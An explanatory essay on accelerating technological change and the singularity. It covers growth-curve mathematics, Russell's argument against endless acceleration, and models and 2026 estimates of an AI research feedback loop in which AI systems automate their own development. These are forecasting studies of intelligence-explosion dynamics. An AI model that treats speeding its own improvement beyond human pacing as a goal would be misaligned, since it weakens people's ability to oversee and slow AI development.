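# Accelerating Change After a Technological Singularity, and Why Growth Curves Cannot Continue Indefinitely

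## The argument about accelerating change and the terms it needs

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances faster over time because each invention makes later ones easier to develop. Some writers expect it to lead to a technological singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and take over further technological progress. After that, they think, decades' worth of change could happen within years. Critics answer that no growth process speeds up forever. The debate is about seventy years old, and part of it persists because people use "growth", "limit" and "singularity" to mean several things.

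### The origin of the term

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology and about changes in the way people live. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life in its familiar form could not go on. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines. The wording is Ulam's summary, although later writers have presented it as von Neumann's.

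The statistician I. J. Good (1965) introduced machines into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He believed that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent" machine and that such machines would design all later ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine before the twentieth century ended. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Designing machines takes intelligence, so the new machine can design a better machine than any human can, and therefore a better one than itself, which humans designed. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

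Chalmers credits the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind.

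The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, linked the singularity to a long historical trend. He argued that biological evolution and technology both build on their own results, and that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. The twenty-first century would therefore contain some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His singularity is the nearly vertical part of the growth curve, where change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

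Chalmers identified three senses of "singularity" in use. In the loose sense, it means any rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself adopted the third sense, Good's intelligence explosion, which does not require anything to become infinite. The loose sense has remained popular. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

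### An event and a property of a formula

A technological singularity would be an event in history. A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a formula's value goes to infinity.

Chalmers gives a case that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. These times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and speed becomes infinite under the formula at the end of that period.

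In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anybody working in the field believes the real quantity will reach infinity. Researchers expect the formula to stop fitting before then, when a factor it omits takes over. Ord points out that such a formula can still be a good one. Even if it fits only briefly, it may describe a rise of many orders of magnitude better than any equally simple rival. Physicists similarly treat singularities as signs of where a model has to fail.

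A technological singularity does not require growth to become infinite. Kurzweil expects a rupture in human history but holds that growth rates, though very large, stay mathematically finite throughout. A proof that nothing physical can become infinite would therefore not refute his forecast. And if machines did overtake people next year, it would not follow that any growth curve was about to go vertical.

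### Level, rate of change, growth rate and acceleration

The level is how much of something there is. If an archive keeps one entry for every invention in a country and holds 1,000 entries on 1 January, its level is 1,000 entries. If it gains 100 more over the year, its rate of change is 100 entries a year. The growth rate is that gain as a percentage of the starting level, here 10 percent.

In the second year the archive takes in 110 entries. The rate of change has risen by 10 entries a year, and this increase is the acceleration. The growth rate is still 10 percent, since the archive already held 1,100 entries. If the second year had brought 105 entries, the rate of change would still have risen, but the growth rate would have fallen to about 9.5 percent. It would then be correct to say both that invention was speeding up and that its growth was slowing.

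If the archive adds exactly 110 entries every year from then on, its acceleration is zero, and its growth rate falls toward zero as the archive gets bigger. Its level, however, keeps rising by 110 entries a year. Saying that growth has "levelled off" is therefore misleading, because the level is still rising.

### Four growth curves

Write A for the level, A₀ for the level at the start, t for the time in years, and dA/dt for the rate of change. Much of the literature, as Ord explains, works with one equation that economists favour:

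dA/dt = k·A^r

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r expresses how strongly the existing level feeds back into further growth.

**Linear growth** (r = 0) follows A(t) = A₀ + k·t. The archive gains the same number of entries each year, however many it already has.

**Exponential growth** (r = 1) follows A(t) = A₀·e^(kt). The rate of change is proportional to the level, so the growth rate and doubling time are constant. When k is 10 percent a year, the doubling time is about 6.9 years.

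Growth is **hyperbolic** when r is greater than 1. For r = 2, the solution is A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t\*), where t\* = 1/(k·A₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A(t) goes to infinity as t approaches the date t\*. Solomonoff's four-year example follows this curve.

**Logistic growth**, or the S-curve, adds a factor that slows growth near a ceiling K: dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K). The solution is A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)·e^(−kt)). The factor (1 − A/K) is close to 1 while A is small compared with K, so growth looks exponential at first. As A approaches K, the factor shrinks to zero and growth stops.

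The table shows the archive's size over time on each curve. Every curve starts at 1,000 entries with a growth rate of about 10 percent. Where growth compounds, it does so continuously, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10,000 entries.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (t\* = 10) | Logistic (K = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,649 | 2,000 | 1,548 |
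| 9 | 1,900 | 2,460 | 10,000 | 2,146 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,718 | infinite | 2,320 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 7,389 | no value | 4,509 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 148,413 | no value | 9,428 |

After five years the exponential and logistic archives differ by about 6 percent, which would be easy to miss in untidy records. After fifty years they differ by a factof almost sixteen. The logistic archive grows fastest in about year 22, when it has reached only half its ceiling and is adding 250 entries a year. Its acceleration is negative after that.

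Growth can also be faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, a possibility Ord thinks most people have overlooked. The equation dA/dt = A·log(A) gives growth that overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date, so a rising growth rate does not by itself establish a mathematical singularity. Ord's example is a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the level would rise as e^(0.05t²), which soon becomes enormous but stays finite, though a reader of the economic models might mistake it for hyperbolic growth.

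### Russell's argument

The writer Peter Russell, in *Blind Spot*, an essay from shortly after the British vote to leave the European Union, connects accelerating change with the question of how long humanity can last. He tells it as a story about evolution. Put as an explicit argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Innovation breeds innovation, so the more there has been, the faster more arrives.
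2. A technological singularity would make the acceleration steeper still.
3. Any single trend may follow an S-curve and flatten out, but the overall rate of change need not flatten with it.
4. The overall rate may have a limit of its own, in what human, social and planetary systems can tolerate.
5. At that limit acceleration ends, but change goes on at the highest possible speed.
6. Pictures of a long human future take for granted that change will be steady and fairly slow.
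7. So nobody can have both a long human future and endless acceleration.

Russell supports the claim that innovation breeds innovation with examples from well before technology. Sexual reproduction combined the genes of two cells in every generation and, by his estimate, sped up evolution a thousandfold. Multicellular life could make new species by rearranging existing kinds of cell, which took less time than evolving new kinds. Speech let an invention outlive its inventor, and people began to use tools to make other tools. In all these cases novelty began to arrive faster, and Russell regards this as the same process that makes money grow at compound interest. Machines that design better machines would be another source of novelty, so he expects a singularity to steepen the curve and complains that its enthusiasts imagine centuries of orderly development afterwards.

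Russell says he uses "exponential" loosely, for any growth that has the general character of the mathematical curve. His example is steeper than an exponential. He supposes that the next twenty years bring as much change as the last fifty, that the ten years after a singularity bring as much again, and that the following five do too. If the periods keep halving, 20 + 10 + 5 + … adds up to 40, and the rate of change becomes infinite in the fortieth year. An exponential curve with the same first two periods would need about 6.7, 5.1 and 4.1 years for the next three, and its rate of change would never become infinite. Exponential growth is enough for the argument, because a rate of change that doubles every decade, as Kurzweil supposed, is about a billion times higher after three hundred years.

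This is a problem for most visions of the far future. Russell's example is *Star Trek*, which is set several hundred years from now, yet the technology aboard the starship stays basically the same over time. People must have stopped inventing, but viewers never learn why. Russell argues that anyone who imagines humanity centuries ahead must first explain how an acceleration as old as life ends.

The usual explanation is that no exponential process goes on forever, and Russell accepts this for any particular quantity. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they fill it, and population, energy consumption and the number of transistors on a chip may each flatten out in the same way. But he is concerned with the sum of all these trends. When one flattens, another takes over, and in his view the successive S-curves are getting steeper and closer together. He gives the same answer to people who expect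 the economy to consume less material or humanity to turn away from greed. Innovation, he argues, would move to other fields and continue to breed more innovation there.

Russell concedes that the overall rate of change could follow an S-curve if there were limits to how fast change can happen. He compares this to a car that accelerates steadily until it reaches its maximum speed, then stops accelerating but keeps travelling at that speed. In the archive example, the yearly intake stops rising, but the archive keeps filling at the maximum rate. Russell thinks many people miss this because they hear "limit" and picture the flat top of the bacterial curve, where growth itself has stopped.

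Russell makes the concession only to meet an objection. Even at the maximum rate, people would live in an "ultra-fast world", which he does not believe anyone could sustain, and he forecasts breakdown. He uses "stress" to mean a failure to adapt to change. People show it as exhaustion, and the atmosphere shows it as carbon dioxide that plants and oceans cannot absorb in time. He compares societies and ecosystems to a wheel that spins faster and faster until it flies apart. Faced with the choice in his conclusion, he gives up the long future and expects the human species to end in perhaps a century or so.

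Russell's reply combines two different limits. A maximum rate is the fastest that innovation can go, and an adaptation limit is the fastest change that people, institutions or ecosystems can adjust to without breaking down. Russell introduces a maximum rate but then describes it as the amount of change that the various systems could tolerate, which is an adaptation limit. In the case of the car, the engine limits the top speed and the road limits how fast the driver can take a bend. Depending on how powerful the engine is, the car may leave the road long before it reaches its top speed, or may never go fast enough to leave it. Which limit comes first is a question of fact, and both differ from a ceiling, which restricts the level rather than the rate of change.

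### The missing unit of change

All of this assumes that the amount of change can be measured. The archive made this look easy by counting each entry equally, whether it was an improved horse harness or the printing press. Kurzweil measures progress in years at the current rate, but this does not define what a year of progress contains. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is unsure what he means by "progress" and guesses that it is some advance in knowledge, understanding or well-being.

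Better data would not settle whether progress is accelerating, as Ord shows with chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in a roughly straight line, so some researchers report that progress in chess is merely linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, each additional 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent.

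One can add a third scale, the share of games won. Take a program that starts 800 points below its opponent and gains 100 points a year, and leave draws aside:

| Year | Elo difference | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo column is linear, the odds column is exponential, and the last column is an S-curve with a ceiling at 100 percent. These columns all describe the same program's improvement, so whether it accelerated, held steady or ran into a limit depends on the column. Ord is not certain that there is a fact about which scale is the natural one.

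If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord concludes that a mathematical singularity survives a switch between odds and Elo points. It does not survive a switch to a bounded scale. Ord's example is reliability. Suppose a machine fails ten times in every thousand hours, and each year its engineers remove one of the ten faults. The average time between failures is 100 hours at the start, 200 after five years, 1,000 after nine, and infinite after ten. These figures follow the hyperbola in the archive table exactly, including the singularity. Measured in failures per thousand hours, the same improvement is a straight line from ten to zero.

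Physicists call this kind of singularity a coordinate singularity because it comes from the way of measuring, unlike an essential singularity, which remains under any measure. A count of joules or transistors at least has a unit fixed in advance, but Russell's argument is about change as a whole. Anyone who wants to test it has to choose a stand-in, such as economic output, computing power or the number of new species, and defend that choice.

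## How decades of change could be compressed into years

### The arithmetic of compression

Change is compressed when a calendar year brings more of it than a year does now. The unit here is one year of change at today's rate, whatever that change consists of. If the rate doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil supposes, each year brings two units after one decade, four after two decades, and 1,024 after a century. The total for the century is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) between year 0 and year 100, which is (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of change at today's rate.

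Kurzweil's own total was about 20,000 years of change. He probably reached it by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The ten decades then hold 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of change, which add up to 20,460. His later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) supports this reading, since he wrote there that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. At end-of-decade rates, the first two decades hold 60 years of change and the next five years hold 40, so the total reaches exactly 100 in year 25. The continuous sum reaches 100 only in year 30.

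This way of counting overstates the total by almost 40 percent, but the doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every twelve years instead of every ten, the century would contain about 5,600 years of change. With a ten-year doubling time, half of the 14,800 years of change fall in the last decade, and the first ten-year period to contain a century of change begins in about year 28. Ordinary exponential growth can therefore compress decades of change into years, but only after about a generation.

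Russell's halving intervals, which run out in year 40, are more abrupt. An exponential has no such end date, because its intervals shrink too slowly. If the rate of change is proportional to e^(kt), then n equal portions of change have arrived by the time

t_n = (1/k)·ln(1 + q·n)

where q depends on the size of a portion. Once n is large, the wait for the next portion is close to 1/(k·n). The waits shrink in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and the sum of that series grows without limit, whereas 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stops at 2.

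The table compares Russell's schedule with the exponential curve that shares its first two intervals.

| Portion of change | Wait if intervals halve | Wait under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2nd | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3rd | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 5th | 1.25 years | 4.1 years |
| 10th | 14 days | 2.1 years |
| 20th | 20 minutes | 1.0 year |

Each portion is as much change as the past fifty years brought. People would eventually live through that much change in a year on the exponential curve, and in twenty minutes on Russell's.

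### Research effort and the century in a decade

Kurzweil extended an existing trend, so anyone who expects compression much earlier than year 28 needs a reason for the trend to steepen. The usual reason is that AI could rapidly increase the supply of research labour. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its computers can support.

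In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. When they wrote, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year.

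They describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, comparing 2,400 percent with 4 percent. The difference in doubling time is smaller, roughly eightyfold, because the AI workforce would double about every two and a half months and the human one about every eighteen years. A small AI workforce would still quickly overtake a large human one. If AI systems could do every part of a researcher's job, and now did 1 percent as much research as people do, they would catch up in about a year and a half.

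Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. When the model includes both effects, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over those ten years (the match with the earlier 600 is a coincidence). A rough calculation shows why the increase must be so large. At 4 percent a year, effort grows about fiftyfold over an ordinary century. Doing the same total work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as many researchers at every stage, which already puts the required increase in the hundreds.

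Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario meets this requirement. It begins when AI research effort equals human effort. By then developers can no longer enlarge their training runs, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the remaining trends have slowed by about 30 percent. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model yields more than three hundred years of progress. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected growth is still a thousand times greater. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless people agree to slow AI development. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into a decade, astronauts would have reached the Moon by the middle of 1929.

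With margins this wide, the exact growth rates matter much less than the starting point. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin at parity, when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. They consider parity likely within two decades, largely because of trends in benchmark scores, although they grant that benchmarks use tidy, self-contained problems, unlike real research. They also chose the tenfold allowance for experiments as a round number rather than measuring it. When a result depends on a patient recovering or a crop growing, extra thinking may help very little.

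They answer that worry by arguing that overall progress is an average across fields. Medicine and particle physics could stand still, they argue, while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough to make up a century's worth of progress between them. The lack of a unit of change becomes a practical problem here, because someone who cares mainly about health would not accept three centuries of progress in mathematics as a substitute for one in medicine, and the growth model provides no way to weigh one against the other.

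Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had already made a similar forecast for biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He called the result a "compressed 21st century". His method was to ask what besides intelligence holds research back, and he named five things:

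- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- the need for data
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems
- constraints that come from people, such as laws and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

He expected intelligent systems to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but not to remove them all. His estimate of a tenfold speed-up already allows for the delays the obstacles would cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure by estimating how much thinking will be available and then reducing the result to account for obstacles. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both forecasts depend on a judgement about how much the obstacles would slow progress.

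In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to improve AI across the industry, and he called for a slower pace.

### The research feedback loop

In the cautious scenario above, AI systems speed up science in general but not their own development. In the research feedback loop, they speed up both. AI systems write better AI software, which lets the same computers run more researchers or more capable ones, and these write better software again. The loop can start quickly because it needs no new factories.

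*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands. The figure could be between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per day of work is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as expert researchers and no more expensive to run than current ones.

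Economists who study innovation describe such a process with one equation:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. One measure is how little computing a given task needs compared with the start.
- dA/dt is the rate at which quality improves.
- E is research effort, in researchers or their equivalent.
- λ (lambda) is the return to extra researchers. Doubling E multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ.
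- β (beta) expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

When the workforce stays the same size, a β of 0 means that the software improves by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If β is 1, it improves by the same amount every year, so growth is linear. Estimates for AI software put β close to 1, so a laboratory with a fixed staff would make roughly linear progress and would have to keep expanding its staff to sustain steady percentage growth.

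Full automation changes where E comes from. If software that is twice as good lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, then E = k·A, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement in the software raises its growth rate. If λ is smaller, the new researchers can't make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows even though machines do all the work.

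Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 2, one doubling of effort yields two doublings of quality and so a fourfold workforce, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. The general growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r uses r for a different quantity, an exponent that here equals 1 + λ − β. This exponent passes 1 exactly when λ/β does, so growth turns from exponential to hyperbolic at the same point.

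I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would not necessarily follow. Full automation completes the feedback loop, but whether progress then speeds up or dies out depends on the returns. The equation also treats every improvement as taking effect immediately, but Ord shows that a mathematical singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero.

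### Estimates of the loop's strength

Nobody has seen AI research run without people, so estimates of r come from the period when people supplied the research effort, E. Suppose E and software quality, A, have each grown at a steady percentage rate. The growth rate of A stays constant only if A^(−β)·E^λ does, so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E must equal λ/β, which is r. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, r is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and find that AI software has probably improved faster.

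Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long. Recent estimates put the current doubling time, from better software alone, at 4.5 months. The doublings after full automation would then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

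Those 17 months begin only when AI systems do all the research. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems could complete AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, which would still be short of full automation.

The equation stops being usable soon after the tenfold mark. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical study from October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues calculate that A reaches infinity after 19 months, given the same values and a first doubling of 4.5 months. On this kind of hyperbola, the growth rate has always risen tenfold by nine-tenths of the way to infinity. The headline tenfold increase therefore comes two months before the formula stops making sense, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down as they approach infinity.

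The 17-month estimate also depends on more than r, so even an exact measurement of r would not settle the date. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the frictions, and duplication should push λ below 1. Halving both of the values that determine r, to 0.70 and about 0.51, leaves r unchanged but reduces the difference between them to about 0.2. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

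And r is far from exact. The central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last of these, for language models, lies wholly above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates that include these:

| Field of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
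|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress researchers credit to software may have come from bigger machines. That would make the estimates too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low. The count of researchers is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a subfield.

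The calculation of 17 months also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers. If larger AI models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not sustain an explosion. Computing power would be less of an obstacle if small experiments could predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether they can.

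### Efficiency and capability

Using a single number for software quality creates another problem. If only the total amount of research labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI software quality into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research they deliver per unit of computing on those tasks.

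Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If efficiency rises quickly while capability stalls, the AI systems finish their own tasks almost at once and then wait for people to do the rest. If capability rises while efficiency stalls, the same computers have to cover more kinds of task, so the AI workforce is spread thinner without growing.

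Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how fast the computing needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen, and checks this against studies of training. Dividing the resulting growth rate by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion requires a return above 1, which this estimate barely exceeds.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks for successive models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If the division of research work between short and long tasks is known, a longer horizon can be converted into a larger automated share. In the baseline calculation, each doubling of the horizon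 automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, and the return on capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60 percent figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. Real research may contain more long projects than the test suite, and at the low end of Tadepalli's range the figure falls to about 30 percent. Even then, the return on capability would be well above 1 with the other inputs at their baseline values, so this part of the argument has some room for error.

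Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, which is a firmer result. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The AI companies could narrow that range by publishing their own figures.

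### Loops that include hardware and the economy

Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues hold the stock of computers fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model the rest of the economy. In their model, advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that tasks are automated fast enough.

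These extra loops help with diminishing returns, but they are slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements, and they are higher for the slower loops. An AI company can put new software to work almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years.

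### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI systems do more of the work of AI research than they did a year ago. Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, show that AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They also show that AI systems carried out 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. For the second figure, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals.

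How much AI speeds up the work depends on more than its share of it. If AI systems did their 26 percent instantly and people did the other 74 percent no faster than before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI systems would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. The actual effect could be larger, because people also use AI in the remaining work, or smaller, because AI systems take time to do their share and someone has to check it. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, which is consistent with this estimate.

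OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August 2026, its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI acknowledged that additional computing power had contributed to such figures and that people still had to steer the work. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Both can be true if the agents are mostly doing more of what they could already do. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model at the time, still failed some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff could complete in hours or days.

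Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. By their calculation, progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reported gains in AI engineers' productivity suggest an increase of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9 percent per point and fourfold at 15 percent.

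On this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and add that the effect per point has been growing recently, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result does not contradict Tadepalli's return on efficiency of just over 1, because they ask how much today's AI systems help people with research, whereas Tadepalli asks whether the trends are fast enough to sustain acceleration as AI systems take over more of the work.

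Outsiders might also notice an acceleration late. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement in AI software on the day it happens, knows the starting rate, and must distinguish steady from accelerating progress with a 5 percent chance of error. With Chan and colleagues' values and improvements of 1 percent each, this takes about 6.6 months, which leaves about ten months before the formula reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, it takes about 17 months and leaves less than two. By then the pace has risen more than tenfold. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, but real observers know much less than the ideal one. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against a loop that is already well under way, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one is just beginning.

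Faster progress inside AI laboratories would not by itself speed up change elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own development. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI systems may surpass people at improving them without becoming much better at work where data are scarce or results are slow to judge. AI software could then improve ten times as fast as it does now while medicine and manufacturing advanced at about their present pace.

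## Why the slowest steps limit the acceleration

The research loop equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but real improvement comes in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test an AI model before it can help with the next one. Ord points out that even feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker builds in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

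### The condition for reaching infinity

The generation time is how long one pass around a feedback loop takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Write T_n for the generation time of the nth round and ΔA_n for the amount that this round adds to the level A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

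- The times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite number.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

In symbols, ΣT_n < ∞ and ΣΔA_n = ∞. Ord calls the first requirement, which lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can finish infinitely many stages. If the total gain is also infinite, the level passes every number before that period ends.

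Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink too slowly. They follow the same pattern as the waits under exponential growth, so their sum has no limit. If the first round takes a year and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, all of them together take ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that speed does not have to keep doubling. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

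Larger gains per round cannot substitute for shorter rounds. If the durations of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date. Each has added a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is also finite.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, given here in years. In the case without a singularity, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. A level of 1 rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits, though it remains finite at every date. In the case with a singularity, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the level. These times add up to about 100.6 years, when the level reaches infinity. After a full century it has risen by only about 516, and the rest of the rise happens in the last seven months. A forecaster who assumed that the curve with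 a singularity was the higher one would be wrong for that whole century.

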